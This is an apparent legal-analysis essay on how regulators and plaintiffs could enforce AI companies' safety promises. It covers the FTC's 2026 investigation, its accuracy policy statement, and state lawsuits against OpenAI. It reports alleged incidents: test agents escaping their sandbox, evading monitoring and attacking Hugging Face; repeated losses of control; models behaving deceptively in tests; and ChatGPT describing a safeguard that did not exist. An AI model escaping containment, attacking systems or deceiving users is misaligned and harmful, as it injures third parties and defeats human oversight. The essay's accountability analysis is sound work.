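If a company says it tests every release for a listed risk and the FTC suspects that it skipped several tests, the agency can send it a civil investigative demand. This is a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The demand is not an accusation, and the company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

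If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law and think a case would serve the public interest, they can vote to issue a complaint. An administrative law judge at the agency hears the evidence, and the commissioners decide any appeal. If the company loses, the FTC orders it to stop the practice, and the company can appeal to a federal appeals court. The agency can instead ask a federal trial court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act.

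Most companies settle. The FTC publishes the proposed consent order, takes comments for 30 days, and decides whether to make the order final. The company usually admits nothing, but the order binds it, typically for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the government can seek a civil penalty for each violation. The FTC adjusts the maximum penalty for inflation each year and set it at $53,088 in January 2025. Each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

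If a company under such an order falsely told 1,000 customers that it had tested a model, it could in theory owe $53 million, though the company and the government usually negotiate the amount.

### Why a first violation costs little

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company knowingly broke a specific FTC rule, or knowingly did something the agency had already condemned in a contested case against someone else. Neither exception applies when a company violates its own model specification. The FTC has no rule on behavior commitments, and the statute excludes consent orders from the second exception, so the agency could not use its settlements with Workado or IntelliVision to seek penalties from OpenAI.

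Refunds are also hard to get. For decades the FTC used Section 13(b) to make companies repay customers or give up their profits. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), where a lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The Court held unanimously that the power to seek a "permanent injunction" does not include the power to seek such payments.

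Section 19 of the FTC Act still allows refunds, but in an ordinary deception case the FTC must first win a final administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that sincerely trained its model to follow a rule, but published the rule too confidently, would probably not have to pay refunds, though it might if it had advertised tests it knew it had never run.

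The FTC can still forbid a company from making further misstatements, require evidence for its future claims about a model, or insist on outside assessments. In 2021 it also got the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms developed with users' photos. Deletion makes sense when a company deceived people to get the data, but much less sense when it described a model wrongly, because correcting the description would end the deception.

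Google and Meta are already under FTC privacy orders, so either could face penalties immediately if it made a false promise about what its chatbot does with personal information. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to be under comparable orders.

### The proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC's fullest account of how Section 5 applies to the behavior of AI models is its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It began with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released the draft on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and published it in the Federal Register six days later (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638). Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026)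 notes that the agency's earlier AI work had mostly concerned claims about what products could do.

According to Sayyed, the FTC infers from the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that the whole industry makes an implied promise that each system tries to give the best answer current technology and the company's resources allow. The evidence is largely slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect answers undistorted by undisclosed objectives. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) summarizes the FTC's conclusion that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can be deception.

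In the draft, the FTC accepts that companies promise only to strive for complete accuracy, and that a system may pursue several objectives at once in ways consumers would expect. It exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. But its examples of improper steering include efforts to promote "equity" or correct for "historical injustices", and it admits in a footnote that the line may be hard to draw.

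A company could avoid liability by telling users what it is doing, but the FTC sets a high standard. In a summary of its draft *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency says the company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of what consumers asked for or would otherwise expect. Reed Smith reads the draft as calling for repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure.

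The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only be the agency's interpretation of Section 5, not a rule whose violation carries penalties. Sayyed argues that to create binding obligations for the whole industry, the FTC has to use the slower rulemaking procedure in Section 18 of the FTC Act.

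### The claim to override state law

The FTC also asserts that its reading of Section 5 can preempt, or override, state laws that conflict with it. In its announcement, the FTC says Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into changing their models' outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. It calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

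The FTC objected, for example, to Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", but Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed its landmark regulations. The FTC calls the act "recently revised" in its summary, so it is unclear how much of the supposed conflict remained.

Sayyed has a convincing answer to the preemption argument. A company could change its model as a state requires and tell users that it has done so. Since the FTC says adequate disclosure can prevent deception, the company could obey both state and federal law. Sayyed adds that preemption is a question for courts, which give limited weight to agency views announced outside formal rulemaking. He would keep only the narrower point that obeying a state law does not excuse a misleading claim. That seems right, because a company that retrains its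 model to comply with a state law but leaves a contradictory promise on its website has still misled people.

Even if the FTC won this argument, states could still sue over broken behavior commitments. The agency objects to laws that make companies alter their models' outputs. A general consumer protection law forbids a company to mislead people about how its model answers questions, without requiring any particular answer.

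### What the critics accept

Sayyed asks for evidence of how consumers understand the slogans. He also wants the FTC to examine each company's statements separately instead of inferring one promise for a whole industry. He criticizes the FTC's evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts, which is mainly one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He thinks the agency should meet a standard similar to the one it sets for advertisers, and suggests that it use its Section 6(b) power to collect information from companies for a study.

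But Sayyed agrees that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect. He also accepts that ordinary deception law applies "without modification" when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about its AI and lacks evidence for it.

ICLE and the joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF raise First Amendment objections, but they likewise allow for cases about what a company tells its customers. The ACLU (2026) points to the interests of users, who make art, video and text with AI, including satire and parody on public issues. An order that changed a model's answers could affect users' speech as well as the company's.

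These critics disagree with the FTC about what the agency can infer from a slogan, but a published model specification often makes that inference unnecessary. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to favor an advertiser, the FTC could quote OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages to compromise objectivity. It would not need to show that "thinking partner" implied the same thing, and it could bring the case without adopting the policy statement.

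### The same document as a promise and a disclosure

A specification could also help the company. If a developer trained its model to respond more gently to users' own writing than an expert reviewer would, and published that aim, it could say it had disclosed the steering. If it had instead published a rule that the model gives its frank assessment, the FTC could use that rule as the promise the developer broke.

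The document would probably help the FTC more than it would help the developer. A disclosure has to reach ordinary users to correct the impression they would otherwise have, and a specification on a separate web page won't reach most of them. A promise doesn't need a minimum audience, and the FTC has based a charge on a Google help page that few people read. A rule too obscure to protect the company as a disclosure can therefore still support a charge, although the FTC would have to prove that the rule was material.

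It is risky for a company to rely on its specification selectively. If OpenAI argued that users knew about one kind of steering because the Model Spec described it, it would have trouble arguing that another sentence in the Spec was never meant for consumers. A company that wants disclosure to protect it would do better to repeat the relevant sentence inside the product, where users will see it when it matters.

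Sayyed recommends that the FTC clarify that "refusal behavior consistent with disclosed policies" does not violate Section 5. This would make publication more valuable, because Anthropic could point to its published ban on helping with biological weapons when Claude refused a question about them. (The draft's exemptions might already cover many such refusals.) But the protection would cover only refusals consistent with the published policy, so Anthropic could not rely on the constitution if it had secretly trained Claude to refuse ordinary questions about a competitor.

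### Pledges made at the White House

Kelley Drye argues that the FTC can enforce the 2023 White House commitments, but the FTC would have to show that a company misled consumers by saying it was keeping them. Breaking the commitments would not be enough on its own, because they are neither a statute nor an FTC order.

For example, a company might repeat on its website that it has committed to external testing of its models for listed risks, then stop the tests and leave the page up. The FTC could charge it with deception, but could not collect a penalty for the first violation unless the company had made the same promise in a consent order.

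Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that companies agreed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, to police their own AI development, and that Trump compared the result to a constitution. Walker also notes that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing. The pledge is therefore easy to keep at first, but it would become useful to the FTC if a company later dropped one of those practices while still advertising its participation.

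### What the Rytr reversal indicates

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. The agency alleged that the feature produced detailed reviews containing facts the user had never supplied. Posting these reviews could deceive shoppers. Rytr agreed to stop selling the feature. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) opened the settlement to 30 days of comment, and the agency later made the order final.

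Ferguson had dissented as a commissioner. In December 2025, when he was chairman, the FTC reopened the order and set it aside. It concluded that the complaint had not alleged a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency would no longer punish a developer just because customers could misuse its tool.

The reversal suggests restraint, but it is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat broken promises. The case against Rytr concerned what the feature enabled other people to do, not a false claim by Rytr about its own product. Under the same chairman, the agency finalized its order against Workado, whose case did concern false claims about its own product. A developer that sold a risky general tool and published no commitments could therefore take some comfort from Rytr, but not one that advertised safeguards it did not have.

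Rytr also shows that a consent order may not last its full term. The FTC can reopen an order if later commissioners disagree with it, so even a 20-year order depends partly on politics.

### The 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), it had opened the investigation that summer. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised part of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident may have later changed the investigation's direction.

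A source described the FTC's investigation to ABC News as a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither the CBS nor the ABC report listed every company involved or described the specific conduct at issue. FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as ABC reports, but a first deception case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring none without an existing order or an applicable rule.

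*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An evaluator may hold test results that investigators want to compare with a company's public statements, so METR's inclusion does not mean the FTC suspects it of anything.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and requested documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), an agency spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations but declined to comment further.

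The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its stock offering to investors. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Such costs and changes are plausible even without a fine, since the FTC can seek an order about future conduct.

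The request for marketing materials is the best public sign that the FTC is considering deception claims. Investigators could compare what the companies told customers about safeguards with internal records of what the companies did. But none of the reports mentions a model specification, a constitution or a safety framework. The agency may regard those documents as marketing, or it may be looking only at advertisements and product pages.

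The reported incidents also fit a deception theory imperfectly. Many involved unreleased models that attacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. An attack on Hugging Face harms Hugging Face and perhaps its users, but it doesn't by itself mislead a ChatGPT customer. An unfairness charge might suit that harm better. To charge deception, the FTC would need a public claim that the incident contradicted, such as a company's statement that it tests dangerous models only in secure isolation.

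Anthropic's promise to be open about how Claude departs from the company's intentions could provide such a claim. Walker reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. A company needs time to find out what happened, so an incident still under review is weak evidence of concealment. An internal document showing that Anthropic confirmed a serious departure and chose to omit it from a system card would be much stronger evidence.

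Some of the evidence could favor the companies. Two days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, OpenAI said it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had performed poorly in safety tests. That would help OpenAI rebut an accusation that its testing never affects its decisions, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI ran every test it had promised for earlier models.

Ferguson has said publicly that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, according to Curi, and he co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which announced that companies must immediately report and fix incidents. But he has also accused AI firms of frightening the public to win regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. Someone with both views might well prefer enforcing the companies' existing promises to writing new safety rules. By early December, however, the FTC had not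 announced a complaint against either company.

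## The state and private lawsuits over AI safety claims

While the FTC was still investigating, at least eleven states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Florida filed in June 2026, eight states filed on October 14, Texas followed later that month, and California filed on November 16. States can generally collect a penalty for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot. No court appears to have ruled on any of these complaints by early December, so their claims about OpenAI's conduct are still allegations. The complaints are nonetheless good evidence of which published statements government lawyers think they can prove false.

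### Florida's complaint

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman. Four of its ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida's courts define a deceptive act in nearly the same words as the FTC, and under the statute they must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. Florida also disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

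Florida's complaint mentions the Model Spec once, in the part on jurisdiction. Florida has to show that its courts have power over OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, which is based in California. It argues that the foundation publishes the "Model Specifications" that set requirements for developing and deploying ChatGPT, including in Florida. A private complaint against OpenAI describes the foundation in almost the same words, so the passage may be little more than boilerplate. Florida doesn't identify any rule in the Spec that ChatGPT broke. Still, if a judge accepts that the Spec sets requirements for a product used in Florida, OpenAI will find it harder to argue later that the Spec is only a research document.

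Florida bases its deception count mostly on marketing. Its lawyers quote OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and a LinkedIn post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". They also cite advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, social media posts about managing health care, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket. According to the complaint, the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

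Most of this language is vulnerable to a puffery defense, because a court can't use evidence to decide whether something is "core to our mission". The post about teenagers is the exception. "Helps" is vague, but "by default" is a factual claim that protections apply without any action by a parent, and a court could test that claim with evidence. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that parents get alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in limited situations. If ChatGPT treats a 14-year-old as an adult unless someone intervenes, the post is misleading. OpenAI will probably contest the facts, since it announced in January 2026 that it was introducing software to estimate users' ages.

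Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". Its main example is GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. OpenAI allegedly moved up the launch to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week. Florida says members of OpenAI's own preparedness team later admitted that the process was "squeezed", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only in this part of its case, and describes it as requiring extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems.

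This part of Florida's case has two gaps. First, the requirements Florida cites may not have applied, because OpenAI's system card rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall and Florida does not allege that the model was high-risk under the framework. Second, Florida does not quote OpenAI telling consumers how long or how thoroughly it had tested GPT-4o. Rushed testing may well be negligent, but it is deceptive only if OpenAI led people to expect something better. Florida could fill the second gap with the system card, which described the testing in some detail.

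The most precise promise in Florida's complaint is that OpenAI would give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Florida alleges, based on a *New Yorker* investigation, that the team got 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Because this is a process promise with a specific number, OpenAI's records should show whether the company kept it. But OpenAI's July 2023 announcement was narrower than Florida's summary suggests. It offered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured *by then*, over four years. OpenAI could argue that the four years had not ended, although that argument is awkward because it had already dissolved the team. Materiality is a bigger problem for Florida, since probably few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

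Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company disclosed that the model could respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. Florida uses the report as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger, and doesn't claim that the disclosure was false. OpenAI's knowledge matters because penalties under the Florida act require a willful violation, meaning that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI can answer that it published the warning, but this is only partly convincing because parents who saw the LinkedIn post are unlikely to have read a technical report.

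Florida's complaint also treats some of ChatGPT's own output as OpenAI's representations, a theory that doesn't depend on published documents. This output includes ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language, which allegedly suggest human characteristics. The pronoun seems a weak basis for a deception charge, since most users know they are talking to software. But the complaint also describes Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, and then it did not. Such a statement describes what the company's system will do, and it reaches the user at the moment when it matters. OpenAI would point to its warnings about inaccurate output, but those would help it much less if tests showed that ChatGPT regularly told people about a safeguard that did not exist.

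Florida asks for an injunction barring OpenAI from continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also seeks damages, the return of profits, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. No later step in the case has been reported.

### The eight suits of October 14

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated the suits, share counsel, and filed complaints with long identical passages. The suits accuse OpenAI of violating state consumer protection laws, according to Phillips (2026) in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. The Arizona Attorney General's Office presents its case as one about deception in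 the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints say that OpenAI's assurances to parents, its nonprofit status, its pledge of computing power, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app all contributed to a false appearance of safety. As contrary evidence, the states cite incidents in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also cite guardrails that users can easily get around and insiders' accounts of hurried testing.

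The age rating is probably the best of these for the states. It is specific, it appears where people download the app, and parents use it to decide what their children may install. It also implies that the model's answers are suitable for a 12-year-old. That makes it an outcome promise, so the states would need to show that unsuitable answers were common or easy to get. A few terrible conversations among hundreds of millions of users might not be enough. OpenAI might also argue that the rating follows the app store's questionnaire, but that would not help it much if it answered the questionnaire incorrectly.

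A claim based on OpenAI's nonprofit status is much weaker. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and its foundation still exists, whereas TRUSTe had stopped being a nonprofit. The states would need to identify a statement that was inaccurate when OpenAI made it and give some reason to think it affected customers.

The states also cite OpenAI's disclosures about agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Montana adds claims under state privacy law, and several suits include claims that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. These privacy claims could succeed even if every safety statement were true or too vague to enforce.

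Penalties vary by state. Iowa's consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation, four times Florida's maximum. Rulings could also vary because the suits are in separate courts. One judge might treat the computing pledge as a promise to consumers while another dismisses it as irrelevant to them, and no state court could settle the question for the others. Many of the allegations resemble those that states made against Meta, which settled in August 2026, so these cases may well end without a ruling on what counts as a promise.

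Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on similar grounds. The state alleges that they broke consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's case is the closest any government has come to suing over a broken process promise about AI safety. It arises from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents that ran on experimental models. The agents escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed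 the attack on July 21 and called it unprecedented.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, California alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, that around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and that they took roughly 17,600 hostile actions over about two and a half days.

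The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts this conduct with OpenAI's public statements. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that its experimental testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen, that it monitored its models robustly, and that its sandboxes were strong enough to keep the models from causing damage outside. California alleges that these statements misled customers and the public, and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

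Two of California's allegations concern specific commitments. The first is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This supports a deception claim only if OpenAI told people it followed them, because a policy that nobody outside the company has seen is not a representation. The second, according to Headwaters Wire, is that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring system called for in its Preparedness Framework. This allegation is more useful because the framework is a published document and whether a monitoring system existed is a question of fact.

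The escape doesn't prove the deception claim by itself. A company can build a strong sandbox and watch it closely, and a model can still escape through an unknown vulnerability. If OpenAI promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the court would have to judge its precautions against those of a careful developer, much as the FTC judged Eli Lilly's. "Constant oversight" is a much firmer claim, and an attack that continues for more than two days and that the company learns of from the victim is strong evidence against it. OpenAI's best reply may be that its monitoring was running but did not identify the activity as an attack. Logs should show whether that is true and whether anyone was assigned to read the alerts.

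"Strict control" and "constant oversight" are California's description of what OpenAI said. California's case would be weaker if OpenAI's own sentences turn out to be hedged or to describe a plan for future models. A statement that was accurate in 2024 could also have become misleading by the summer of 2026 if OpenAI left it online after changing how it tested.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was, and how many took place before the statements at issue. It is more damaging as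 evidence of what OpenAI knew. If OpenAI had recorded dozens of escapes by June 2026, it had good reason to correct any statement that its tests were contained, but it did not yet have that reason if it found most of them by searching old logs after July.

OpenAI could also argue that consumers don't choose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. *Kasky v. Nike*, which arose partly under the same statute, is a good answer to part of this argument, since it concerned how Nike made its shoes, and buyers may care how a company behaves while making a product. Business customers who give OpenAI's agents access to their systems have a more practical reason to care. If OpenAI cannot contain agents in its own laboratory, these customers may reasonably wonder whether the agents they use are safe. California acknowledges, however, that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models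 that it removes during experiments, so the incident is weaker evidence about ordinary ChatGPT use than it might seem.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. When the attorney general sues over misleading statements, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer relied on them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California also alleges a public nuisance, which depends on whether OpenAI's conduct endangers the community and doesn't require a published statement. According to Boone, the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the allegedly risky practices.

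Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can produce a large total, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. A company with 100,000 violations would owe $250 million at the full $2,500 each. Violations are harder to count for a statement on a web page than for a brochure, because the company posts the page once and an unknown number of Californians read it.

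OpenAI's public response focuses on what it did after July. A spokesperson quoted by Smalley said that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing further cases. The spokesperson added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Neither point directly rebuts the deception claim. Later openness doesn't make an earlier statement true, though it may reduce a penalty or make an injunction less necessary. Other companies have also lost control of agents, which suggests that containment is hard. This helps OpenAI against a charge of carelessness, but if containment is that hard, OpenAI also had more reason not to promise it.

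The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, after the state had opened a formal investigation in August. California alleges that the company replied with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and will continue to. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes a group of 15 states that are also pressing the company about the attack.

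Even if California wins, the judgment may not settle whether a safety framework is a promise to consumers. A judge could find that the testing was an unfair practice or a public nuisance and order changes without deciding what OpenAI's statements meant. A ruling on the fraudulent-practice theory would be far more useful as precedent for behavior commitments.

### What private plaintiffs have to prove

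Most private suits against OpenAI concern serious injuries or deaths, and their main theory is that ChatGPT is a defective product. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, is typical. Most of its seven counts are for product liability and negligence, and one is under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more cases on October 14, after a dozen earlier ones. Many of these cases are now in a coordinated proceeding in the California courts.

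*Raine v. OpenAI* makes the most direct use of the Model Spec. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents allege encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They sued in August 2025 and amended their complaint that October to focus on changes in OpenAI's rules. They allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the first Model Spec directed it to keep the conversation going and encourage the user to seek help. In February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI allegedly moved suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section about taking care in risky situations.

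The parents therefore argue largely that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's published rules and that those rules were dangerous. In a product liability case, a plaintiff can use the Spec as a design document that shows the defect, without having to show that any customer read it. A deception claim instead requires a good rule that the model broke. The same case could include both claims if ChatGPT kept talking, as the Spec instructed, but also encouraged self-harm, which the Spec prohibited.

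In its November 2025 response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid getting around safeguards. The 100 correct responses are relevant to the adherence rate and to whether OpenAI trained the model to handle such conversations, but they are a poor defense if the model became less reliable as the conversation went on. The terms-of-use argument is weak against any claim based on OpenAI's promises to protect teenagers, since those promises are also meant to protect teenagers who break the rules.

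The Lines complaint also includes a count for negligent undertaking. In general, a company that takes on the job of protecting someone must do it with reasonable care, and may be liable if its carelessness increased the danger or if people relied on its protection. A published commitment to detect users at risk could be evidence that the company took on that job. For injured people, this claim might be more useful than a deception claim, because it compensates physical harm and the plaintiff can sometimes win without having read the company's safety documents. It doesn't help a subscriber who wasn't hurt but paid for a carefully tested model and got an untested one.

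That subscriber would probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law and would face several obstacles. Marc Kasky sued Nike on behalf of the public without claiming any loss of his own. California voters ended such suits in 2004 by requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property as a result of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that buyers of locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." met this requirement by alleging that they would not have bought them otherwise. A paying ChatGPT customer could make the same argument. A user of the free version would have a harder time, and courts have disagreed about whether giving up personal data counts as a loss of property.

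Plaintiffs who allege misrepresentation also have to show that they relied on it. The California Supreme Court eased this rule in the *Tobacco II* cases (2009), where it held that only the named plaintiffs in a class action need to prove reliance, and that someone exposed to a long advertising campaign doesn't have to identify a particular advertisement. This helps plaintiffs challenge claims such as "safe by default" if OpenAI repeated them often enough, but not a sentence that appeared only on page 30 of a safety framework. To sue over such a sentence, a lawyer will need a client who read it, perhaps a business that reviewed the framework before buying.

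Arbitration may keep many of these claims out of court. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator and bar class actions, unless the customer opts out soon after signing up. Few people would bother to arbitrate alone over a $20 subscription. But minors can usually void a contract, and California does not enforce terms that prevent a customer from seeking an injunction for the public's benefit in any forum. The agreement also does not bind state attorneys general, because they never signed it. The US Supreme Court applied that reasoning to a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002).

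A nonprofit advocacy group could instead use the Unfair Competition Law to ask a California court to block further development of the most advanced models. It might cite company leaders' warnings, such as Altman's 2015 remark, which the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world.

Standing would be an early issue because the group probably could not claim that the companies' statements had misled it into buying something. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can have standing if it spent its own resources responding to an unfair practice, apart from what it spent on the lawsuit. A group that already worked on AI safety would have to separate the work it did because of the companies' conduct from the work it would have done anyway.

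Such a suit would also be a poor way to enforce behavior commitments. An executive who warns that AI might be catastrophic has not promised that it is safe, and has arguably done the opposite. The warnings are better evidence that the companies knew of a danger, which supports a claim of unfair conduct. A court that thought a company had overstated its safeguards would be much more likely to order it to correct the statement than to stop building models.

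### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, removes several of these difficulties for safety frameworks. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so, or about catastrophic risks from their models. The state doesn't have to prove that a framework was aimed at consumers or that anyone read it.

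These duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not cover rules on flattery, political balance or teenagers' emotional well-being unless a company includes them in its framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its seriousness, and only the attorney general can collect it.

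False statements are exempt if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances, whereas good faith is no defense under Section 5. The exemption seems fair to a company that misjudged a model after careful testing. It does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could be penalized for violating it, even if the exemption covers its claim that it complied.

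In February 2026, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to keep safety commitments that SB 53 had made binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman called the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework requires extra safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it did not believe the model had this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

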